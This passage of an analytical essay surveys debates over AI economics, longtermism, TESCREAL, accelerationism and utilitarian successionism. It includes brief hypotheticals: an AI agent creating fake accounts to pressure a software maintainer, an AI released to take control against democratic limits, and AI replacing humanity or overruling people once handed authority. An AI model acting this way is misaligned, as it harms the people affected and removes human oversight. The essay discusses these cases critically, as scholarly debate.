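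Amodei accepts Andreessen's argument only for the short term. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to become more productive at the remaining 10% and to earn more. He thinks AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that workers no longer benefit in this way, and society will have to reorganise its economy. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, though he expects people to find new things to do. He wrote in February 2025 that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention, which is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's point about bargaining power. He also thinks the price of land may rise dramatically, which would hurt people who spend much of their income on rent.

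### Regulation and the poor

Andreessen wants very little regulation. He says a campaign against technology has run for 60 years under names that include "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety". He calls the precautionary principle, under which governments hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, "deeply immoral". He thinks markets discipline companies well enough because customers can leave a bad seller. That works when a chatbot gives its user poor advice, but much less well when the victim isn't a customer, as when someone uses AI to help make a virus.

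He also relies on markets to help the poor. He argues that markets have lifted more people out of poverty than anything else, and that the richest people end up using the same phones and chatbots as everyone else. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

Amodei complains about needless regulation too, especially of clinical trials and nuclear power, but he doesn't expect markets to be enough. Annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. He notes that mobile phones spread across Africa without charity, but automation could make it harder for countries that haven't yet industrialised to catch up.

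His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. It would take the full 10, since at that rate an income of $2,000 per person grows to about $5,000 in 5 years and $12,400 in 10. He stresses that this will not happen by default and wants companies, governments and donors to work for it.

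Altman's position in 2025 was between the two. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem, making AI reliably do what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. He raised the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a share of computing power to spend on AI, but thought driving prices down might be enough. Society would set "broad bounds" within which users had a lot of freedom.

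Both executives put more weight on the dangers in 2026. In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that calls for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices and for progressive taxes to spread the gains. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

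Altman's change was larger. In *The Gentle Singularity* he had written that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Andreessen's manifesto lists cartels among its enemies, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel.

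### Accelerationists and longtermists

Accelerationism is the view that AI and other technology should be developed as fast as possible, with few restraints. The word also refers to the ideas of a 1990s group around the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick, which wanted to speed up capitalism so that it would transform society. In his manifesto, Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for a cycle in which markets and inventions drive each other forward. He also names two anonymous leaders of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, among his "patron saints". This online movement took its name from effective altruism and calls people who want to slow AI "decels" or "doomers". 404 Media reported that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle when the manifesto came out.

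Critics often group accelerationists with longtermists, and the two do have similar views. Andreessen wants Earth's population to reach 50 billion and then grow far beyond that as people settle other planets, which is very similar to Bostrom's hopes for space. Both groups have roots in transhumanism, and some accelerationists would accept AI replacing humanity.

Longtermists and Andreessen disagree on AI policy and back rival election campaigns. Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he sees as a campaign against technology, while Bostrom's 2003 paper gives reducing that risk priority over faster technological development. They also disagree about who can be trusted to plan. Longtermists estimate the probability of disasters and ask governments and donors to act on the results. Andreessen thinks central planners can never know enough, and he accuses credentialed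 experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives".

Someone who wants the fastest possible progress has to believe either that the danger is very small or that future generations count for little compared with people who could be saved now. Bostrom's 2026 model shows how far the second belief can justify fast progress. Andreessen can't easily hold that belief, because he says "we owe the past, and the future". His case therefore depends on the danger being small, but he gives no estimate of it in his manifesto.

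## The argument that longtermism serves the wealthy

The longtermist case and the case for fast AI would both leave AI companies with their present owners. Crary thinks this helps explain longtermism's success. She argues in her 2023 essay that longtermism gained money and influence because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that made its donors wealthy, and that its arguments are too weak to explain its rise.

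Her argument uses two ideas from social theory. A class interest is what a group stands to gain or lose through its shared economic position, whether or not its members think about it. Landlords, for example, have a class interest in high rents. An ideology, in the critical sense, is a set of ideas widely accepted partly because it makes an existing distribution of power look justified. The divine right of kings is a standard example.

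### From measuring wellbeing to pleasing donors

Effective altruists and longtermists compare actions by how much wellbeing they produce. They try to do this from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", which favours no person, place or period. This lets them compare a malaria net in Malawi with a research grant in Oxford. Crary objects that this detached view misses the injustices that social movements protest against.

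Suppose two children go hungry, one because of a drought and the other because a mining company drove her family off their land. A measure of wellbeing records the same loss for both. But the second family has a claim against the company, and the company may do the same to the next village. Someone who knows nothing about the eviction or the laws that allowed it will miss both facts.

Some effective altruists reply that their method allows them to support a land-rights campaign. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have argued that effective altruists can assess social movements as well as medicines, and others add that they can use qualitative evidence from sociology or political theory. Crary rejects this because she thinks the detached viewpoint itself hides injustice. The reply addresses part of the example, since a utilitarian who learns that the company will evict more families can count their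 suffering and back the campaign. But it doesn't address what the company owes the family it has already evicted, because a total utilitarian would want the company to compensate that family only if doing so had good effects. This is a serious objection to utilitarianism but a weaker one to longtermism, which people can hold on other grounds.

Crary infers that longtermists leave ownership and power unquestioned. Her main evidence is how MacAskill and Ord treat climate change in their books. Between them they discuss clean energy, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which governments could adopt without changing who owns what. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but then recommends donating to effective non-profits, and Crary calls his talk of systemic change "empty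 rhetoric".

Longtermists can't easily defend this omission by saying that political change is too hard to measure. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their AI safety figures, and they could have made equally rough guesses about a campaign to tax large fortunes or put employees on company boards. MacAskill has since taken up the concentration of power as a cause, but he mainly worries that a small group will use AI to seize control, and he says much less about the wealth and power that technology companies' owners already have.

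The argument also holds that rich people fund longtermism because it requires so little of them. Crary writes that longtermists exempt the economy that made their donors rich from criticism, which lets donors think their success has singled them out to save the world. In her 2026 talk, she quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says the ideas suit billionaires "because you’re not telling them that they shouldn’t be billionaires". She says a longtermist would tell Musk that a large racial discrimination case in California over his treatment of his workers was a small concern next to saving humanity.

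The donors' money then gives longtermists influence that Crary thinks their arguments don't justify. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that donors had pledged $46 billion to effective altruism, and MacAskill put the figure at $30 billion the next year. Money like this pays for institutes, fellowships and prizes, so a graduate student who finds longtermism plausible can make a career of it. It may also discourage dissent. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said colleagues had urged them not to publish a critique of the field in case it upset funders. Crary adds that tax exemptions for charities cost the public large sums, and that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend them.

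If ten philosophers defend ten views about how to do good, and donors fund only the views that let them keep their companies, those views will have the most institutes and students twenty years later. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every philosopher and donor was honest.

Singer also disagrees with the longtermists. He doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. If it is, he wrote in 2021, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and if it isn't, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway". Crary uses this dispute to show how far longtermists have moved from effective altruism's early concern with present suffering, but she thinks Singer would still overlook structural injustice because he shares their detached method.

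Her class argument therefore applies to malaria nets as well. A billionaire who pays for nets keeps his companies, just as one who pays for AI safety research does. Class interest might explain why rich donors prefer either cause to a campaign for wealth taxes, but it doesn't explain why some of them chose longtermism over nets. Perhaps they like technology, or the arguments persuaded them.

### The Californian Ideology and the missing past

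In 1996 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published "The Californian Ideology", an essay about the people who were getting rich from digital technology. They argued that this "virtual class" had combined the individualism of San Francisco's counterculture with Silicon Valley's faith in free markets, so its members could be "hip and rich". Kessler borrows their approach to study longtermism as a newer part of the technology industry's outlook.

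Kessler's main point is that longtermism hides the history of how some places became rich and others poor. People who believed in progress used to look to the past for evidence that life was getting better. Longtermists look almost entirely to the future, and because they expect it to contain vastly more people than are alive today, the past and present look small by comparison. The article's example is All Souls College, Oxford, which benefited from the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people worked. A longtermist choosing between a research institute in Oxford and a clinic in Barbados would ask what each could achieve from now on, and how Oxford came to have more money would not affect the answer.

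The most damaging passage critics cite comes from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally prioritize worse-off countries. Crary points out that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. The passage shows how someone who starts by counting everyone equally can end up ranking lives by economic output. But longtermist donors don't seem to have acted on this reasoning, since they have funded research on AI and pandemics rather than hospitals in rich countries.

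Some of Kessler's other evidence is weaker. Kessler counts Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among those using longtermist ideas because he wants a trillion people to live in space and fears "stasis and rationing" on Earth. Bezos has credited much of this vision to the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who was promoting space colonies in the 1970s. Kessler also writes that Bostrom saw the slave trade and the Holocaust as "mere ripples" on a great sea. Bostrom's 2002 paper applies the phrase to disasters including the two world wars, epidemics and the Bhopal chemical leak, but names neither of Kessler's examples. Bostrom called these events tragic for the people they affected, but said they hadn't changed humanity's long-term fate.

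### False, convenient or insincere

Critics of longtermism often treat three claims as one: that its ideas are false, that they spread because they suit powerful people, and that the people who say they hold them don't believe them. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

To show that longtermism is false, a critic has to find a flaw in its premises or reasoning, regardless of who paid for the research. For example, preventing someone from ever existing might not be a loss, or it might be impossible to predictably affect the far future. Crary accepts that she has to find such a flaw, which is why she spends so much of her 2023 essay on the detached method. She criticises the philosopher Kieran Setiya, whose review of MacAskill's book she otherwise admires, for considering only the arguments and not the effects longtermism has in the world.

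Supporting the claim that longtermism spread because it was convenient requires comparisons, for example showing that equally good but less convenient ideas received less money, or that donors lost interest in longtermism when it conflicted with their interests. Bostrom's main papers came out before most of the technology money arrived, so donors didn't commission the basic ideas, but they could still have chosen which ones to spread. Crary observes that AI leaders moved towards accelerationism during Trump's second term. This fits her theory, because they dropped a philosophy that called for caution when a more convenient one became popular.

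OpenAI's leadership crisis in 2023 is evidence both for and against her. Kessler cites a report that the board members who tried to remove Altman thought he was doing too little about longtermist concerns. If longtermism served only the interests of owners, it's hard to see why it would lead directors to dismiss the head of the most successful AI company. But staff and investors objected, Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left the board. So longtermists had influence at OpenAI, but not enough to win when a lot of money was at stake.

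Crary's claim about convenience also depends on her claim that the ideas are false. If arguments for longtermism such as Greaves and MacAskill's were good, people might have accepted it because of them, and there would be less need to look for hidden interests.

The charge of insincerity is about individuals, so the best evidence is what they say in private and what they give up. Bankman-Fried is the clearest case. Shortly after FTX collapsed, he agreed in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, promised to give away most of their fortune, which is evidence of sincerity. Crary thinks many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but says that "their sincerity is no argument against the corruption of a movement". This fits the rest of her argument, because sincere believers usually spread an ideology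 better than cynics do.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, connect the ideas behind AI to the much older eugenics movement. In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why anyone wants to build AGI. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations and histories of eugenics. They conclude that the goal came from seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

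Extropianism is the early form of transhumanism that developed around More's institute and email list. Singularitarians look forward to a "singularity", when an AI starts improving itself and quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. Cosmists want to settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia, and its best-known modern advocate is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI.

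Torres told Truthdig that the acronym began as a way to save words. Whenever the two wrote about Bostrom, for instance, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. They had to give similar explanations for other people, and concluded that the seven groups made up one movement.

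They trace this movement to eugenics through transhumanism. The first wave of eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and people with "undesirable" traits to have fewer, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

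Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survived along with the ideas. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to praise for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Bostrom also wrote a racist email in the mid-1990s, and Crary considers his January 2023 apology for it racist too.

Transhumanism has a real link with eugenics, but the link is much weaker for effective altruism, whose founders built on Singer's argument that rich people should help the global poor. A transhumanist who wants adults to be free to improve themselves also differs from a government that sterilises people against their will. Torres replies that this "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That might happen if parents felt forced to modify their children because everyone else had done it.

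The further claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI needs separate support. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't share them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial explanation, in which companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". Ideology probably explains the first companies better, because AGI was an unfashionable goal with no obvious profit in it when Hassabis and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010. By the time Meta's Mark Zuckerberg joined the race in 2024, there was enough money in AI to explain his decision without ideology.

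### Replies to the acronym

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym captures something. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do a lot to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

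But people who share the assumptions behind a debate can still differ in some of their beliefs, a distinction Brennan thinks Torres rarely makes. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label lets critics attribute the worst traits of any member to the whole group.

Torres also criticises the group's thought experiments. In one, Yudkowsky argues that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck of dust in their eyes. Brennan replies that philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time to test their principles, and that almost nobody acts on them. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that the danger comes from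 this. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past some point, but they find it hard to say where that point should be.

Brennan is less convincing in claiming that Torres and longtermists disagree only about facts. He says that people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But two people can agree on all the facts and still choose different priorities. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of killing a billion people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The first would kill 100 million people on average and the second 8 million, so someone who counts only people alive now would work on the first. Someone who also counts even 10¹⁴ future people would work on the second, since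 it would cost 100 billion lives on average. This is also why Crary is so troubled by MacAskill's "best guess" that some humans would survive 15 degrees of global warming. When extinction dominates the calculation, their survival can make an enormous catastrophe look like a lower priority.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the acronym from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they discuss both the acronym's faults and the limits of "bourgeois futurism", which they want to replace with a left-wing futurism, so they share some of Crary's suspicion of billionaires. Transhumanism has a history on the left. The scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who anticipated many of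 its themes in the 1920s, both became Marxists, and Hughes has argued for more than twenty years that governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone. On this view, the problem with billionaires' plans for AI is that billionaires would own it, and a socialist could want AGI under public ownership.

### Whether an idea's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres and Gebru of it and asks whether the political philosopher John Rawls's support for eugenics should discredit everything others have built on his work. Presumably it shouldn't. Huxley's views on eugenics have no bearing on whether an AI could escape human control.

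Critics of longtermism have origins and interests too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to twentieth-century theological arguments about whether people can build heaven on earth. Crary ends her 2026 talk by calling for humanities research to be protected as a defence against longtermism. As a philosophy professor, she belongs to a group that would benefit from this, but her advice could still be good.

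The best defence of arguments like Crary's is that a belief's suspect origin can still be a reason to have less confidence in it. People often believe things because others they trust believe them, and this makes sense only if those others would probably have said something different had the belief been false. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory and then learns that a respected institute supports it. If the institute would support a true theory 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, the person's confidence should rise to 75%. But suppose the institute's donors like the theory so much that the institute would support it 80% of the time even if it were false. Then the person's confidence should rise only to about 53%. The donors' influence makes the institute's support much weaker evidence for the theory, without being evidence against it.

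Experts' financial interests matter more when people can't check their claims for themselves. Anyone can check the arithmetic in Bostrom's comparison of delay and extinction and decide whether they accept his premises. They can't check expert estimates of the danger from AI in the same way, and Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend heavily on those estimates. If many of the experts work for organisations that rely on a few donors or on AI companies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The opposite bias is also possible, because people whose shares are worth more when AI looks safe have a reason to play down the danger. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, argue that the wealth and power of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they're right, a lack of criticism in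 those publications isn't good evidence that the critics are wrong.

Crary's argument holds up better under this test than the eugenics argument does. Few people today believe in AI risk because Huxley did, so his motives are little evidence of whether they are right. Donors, however, still pay for research, conferences and careers, and their preferences may affect what people believe now. Gebru and Torres can reply that the discriminatory attitudes are still common in the movement, but showing how common they are would take a survey rather than a few shocking quotations.

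### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres have another argument against AGI that doesn't depend on its history. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. If software is built to find tumours in breast scans, they can run it on thousands of scans and count the tumours it misses. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system meant to do any task. Gebru and Torres write in their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want researchers to build systems with clearly defined tasks instead.

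Gebru and Torres are right that AGI is poorly defined. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects competing definitions, including OpenAI's, which describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That definition describes what customers might pay for but gives engineers little help deciding what to test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also objects to AGI as the field's main goal, partly because researchers disagree so much about what it is and what risks it brings. A reader could accept this criticism of AGI while rejecting everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics.

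Evaluators can test whether a general system will help with a particular crime or cheat on a particular task, and companies can fix some of the problems they find. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model will be safe in situations nobody thought to test. The main drawback of Gebru and Torres's proposal is that it would give up whatever only general AI can do. If Amodei is right about medicine, that includes most of the cures he hopes for, but if he is wrong and specialised systems could produce most of them, the proposal would give up much less.

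Torres has gone much further elsewhere, calling for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while 96% do now, and that many disabled people would die without modern technology. This is a strong argument against halting all innovation, but a weak one against preferring narrow tools, such as software that reads scans, to a machine that does everything.

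### Whether language models can be agents

Crary also argues in her 2026 talk that AI companies may not be heading towards AGI at all. She describes language models as systems sensitive to how often expressions occur in their data. To improve themselves and set off explosive growth, she says, they would need agency, which she defines as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She finds it unclear why anyone should expect this of a language model, and calls the hope that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

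By the end of 2026, language models were clearly agents in the practical sense of pursuing a goal through many steps, using tools and correcting mistakes. A programmer could give one a bug report, and it would search the code, write a fix, run the tests and try again if they failed. Crary's description of the models is also out of date. Companies now train them both to predict text and, through rewards, to complete tasks such as fixing software.

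Models that write code can also help build better models. Each model could make the next one arrive sooner, though this isn't the runaway process singularitarians expect as long as people direct the work.

Crary could reply that none of this is agency in her sense, because an agent can fix a bug without asking whether the bug is worth fixing. But a system can do a lot of work, or a lot of damage, without asking such questions. For example, an agent told to get its code into a public software project might create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer would be just as badly off whether or not the agent had considered if it should do this.

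Her criticism of longtermists for ignoring ownership doesn't depend on her doubts about the technology. Ownership matters more because AI agents have turned out to be useful. They can do work that companies used to pay skilled people to do, so their owners stand to receive income that would otherwise have gone to those people as wages.

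## The charge that utilitarians would accept the replacement of humanity

Crary complains that longtermists ignore who owns AI, while Dan Hendrycks worries about what some of them might do with it. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, so he takes the danger from AI as seriously as most longtermists do. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing people with AIs, and that employees who lean towards the theory have too much influence over how AI develops.

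The argument starts from the premise that total utilitarians are impartial and have no reason to prefer humans to another species just for being human. If conscious AIs are possible, they might get far more wellbeing than people do from the same electricity. A utilitarian would then want resources to go to the AIs, even if people had to go without.

Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies want people to die out, but he fears that they would risk it. If voters decided to limit AI's power and keep people in charge of society, a utilitarian who expected AIs to govern better, or to lead much happier lives, might see the decision as a terrible waste and release an AI able to take control.

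### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that enjoys everything far more than anyone else does. If a meal gives a person one unit of wellbeing and the monster a thousand, a utilitarian with a hundred meals to share would give the monster all of them, as long as it kept enjoying them more than people would. Nozick found it unacceptable that the theory seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

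Utilitarians could once reply that no such creature exists. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers might one day build one. They call it a "super-beneficiary" because they think "monster" could be offensive, and they describe it as "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Hendrycks sees the new name as an attempt to make the idea more palatable.

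Software could become a super-beneficiary in several ways. It might need little energy to keep running. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one person for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Software might also be happier. Evolution probably made pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can do as much good. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. And on theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants, a program that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would be very easy to satisfy.

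The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper blurs two ideas. Its definition describes a single being that benefits more than any human could, but its first example is that digital minds could soon outnumber people. A billion programs, each about as happy as a person, are not a utility monster, and the case for sharing with them is much like the case for sharing with foreigners.

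The sheer number of digital minds would cause trouble for people who reject utilitarianism too. Suppose a government has $10 trillion a year for a universal basic income and ten billion people to support, so each gets $1,000. If 990 billion digital minds then qualify, each recipient gets $10, which might be enough to run a program but not to support a person. Digital minds would also have 99% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that anyone who thinks AIs could deserve equal treatment has to limit either AIs' equality or their freedom to multiply.

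### What the split of 99.99% to 0.01% shows

Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian view implies that people should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish" once people are no longer useful. They then look for a way to avoid this conclusion. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Hendrycks describes the last option as AIs getting the cosmos while people live in "a terrarium".

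Humans could live very comfortably on a small share of the future economy set aside for them. If that economy were a million times the size of today's, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times everything people produce now. The AIs would get the other 99.99%, so a total utilitarian would lose only 0.01% by agreeing to the split.

If the two sides would otherwise fight, each with an even chance of taking everything, a utilitarian who fights for the AIs can expect about 50% of the best outcome, compared with 99.99% from compromising. People would become a hundred times richer by compromising, whereas fighting would give them a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom use the split to show that both sides could get most of what they want. They don't present it as a forecast or as humanity's fair share.

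They add that people might find the compromise at least 90% as good as having everything. Whether they would depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, having everything in an economy a million times today's would add six such amounts, while a compromise that made people a hundred times richer would add two, or a third of the possible improvement. On that assumption, the future economy would have to be 10⁴⁰ times today's for the compromise to give people 90%. The claim is more plausible if people run out of things to want well before they are that rich.

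The bigger weakness is that a strict utilitarian would have reason to break the agreement later, since humanity's 0.01% could support 10³⁴ digital minds on Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ for the Virgo Supercluster. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the harder problem is stopping one side from trampling the other once it has the power. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement. Hendrycks has good grounds for suspicion, because he asks what utilitarians would do if they had to choose between human survival and nearly all the possible wellbeing.

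He also points out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk, longtermists' main concern, refers to intelligent life, which could include AIs. Some people at FHI therefore used "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. If the last person died and happy AIs then took over the galaxy, that would be a disaster for humanity but perhaps not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### Utilitarian and accelerationist successionists

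Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, is older than effective altruism. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1989 that he had cheerfully concluded that humanity was in "its last century".

Utilitarian successionists care about wellbeing, while accelerationist ones care about intelligence, complexity or the use of energy, and many of them think evolution is heading towards AI anyway. An accelerationist could call a galaxy full of brilliant machines that felt nothing progress, but a utilitarian would value it no more than an empty galaxy.

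Hendrycks's examples of accelerationists include Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people shouldn't resist it. Another is Guillaume Verdon, an e/acc leader who appears on Andreessen's list of patron saints under his pseudonym, "Beff Jezos". Verdon thinks that staying attached to the human form gets in the way of increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe. Sutton is harder to classify than Hendrycks suggests, because he has also said that extinction would be OK if people were really keeping the universe from being the best it could be, which a utilitarian might also say.

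The evidence about Google's co-founder Larry Page is second-hand. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk argued with Page about this for years. But *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts an October 2026 post in which Musk said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Many readers thought the post endorsed replacement, though Musk didn't say that people should disappear.

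Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want to become digital beings themselves. On what Torres calls the "coexistence view", such successors should be created but should not replace ordinary humans. Torres finds this implausible because the successors would see people as useless and a waste of resources. Shulman and Bostrom's arithmetic partly answers this objection. Supporting humanity would take almost none of a very rich civilisation's resources, which is enough of an answer if the successors care even slightly about people, but not if they are strict maximisers.

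### How common these views are

The only figures Hendrycks gives are the impressions of one person, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than people, and that about 5% would accept it because they expect AIs to be better at surviving. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports meeting people in San Francisco who would accept extinction if something better replaced humanity, but thinks the view is uncommon and that most people there want humanity to survive. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks that few people hold the view, but says in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence".

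Existing surveys don't settle whether the charge is true. IFLScience describes one that asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put the chance at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the survey's framing of the question. The answers don't show how many of the researchers would accept extinction, since a person can think it likely and be horrified by it.

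Researchers running a proper survey would first have to decide whom "AI professionals" includes. A random sample of everyone who works on machine learning could miss the few hundred people who make the important decisions at leading companies. The researchers would need to ask separately whether replacement is likely, whether it would be acceptable, and whether the respondent would help bring it about. They would also have to specify how people disappear, since having fewer children over several centuries is very different from being killed. Asking the public the same questions would show whether the industry's views are unusual.

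Some respondents would have reason to lie. Hendrycks mentions Michael Druggan, who left Musk's company xAI after posting successionist opinions and said the posts were the reason. Researchers can protect people like him with a list experiment. They give half the sample four harmless statements, give the other half the same four plus "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the extra statement, and no one has had to reveal their own view of it. But distinguishing 10% from 5% this way would take several thousand respondents.

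Hendrycks's evidence of influence is mostly about effective altruists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works on strategy at Anthropic, and Hendrycks says effective altruists also hold leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind. These jobs show that the movement has influence, but effective altruists needn't be utilitarians, and utilitarians needn't accept extinction. The number of people who would accept extinction could therefore be much smaller than the number with ties to the movement.

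Support seems more widespread for "handover", in which humanity survives but lets AI decide where society goes. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think people should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts the denial and cites Teslo's guess that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Neither that guess nor Critch's figures come from a survey.

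People can support handing control to AI for humanity's sake, just as they might give up driving if self-driving cars crashed less. But if the AI later decided that the resources people use would do more good elsewhere, nobody could overrule it.

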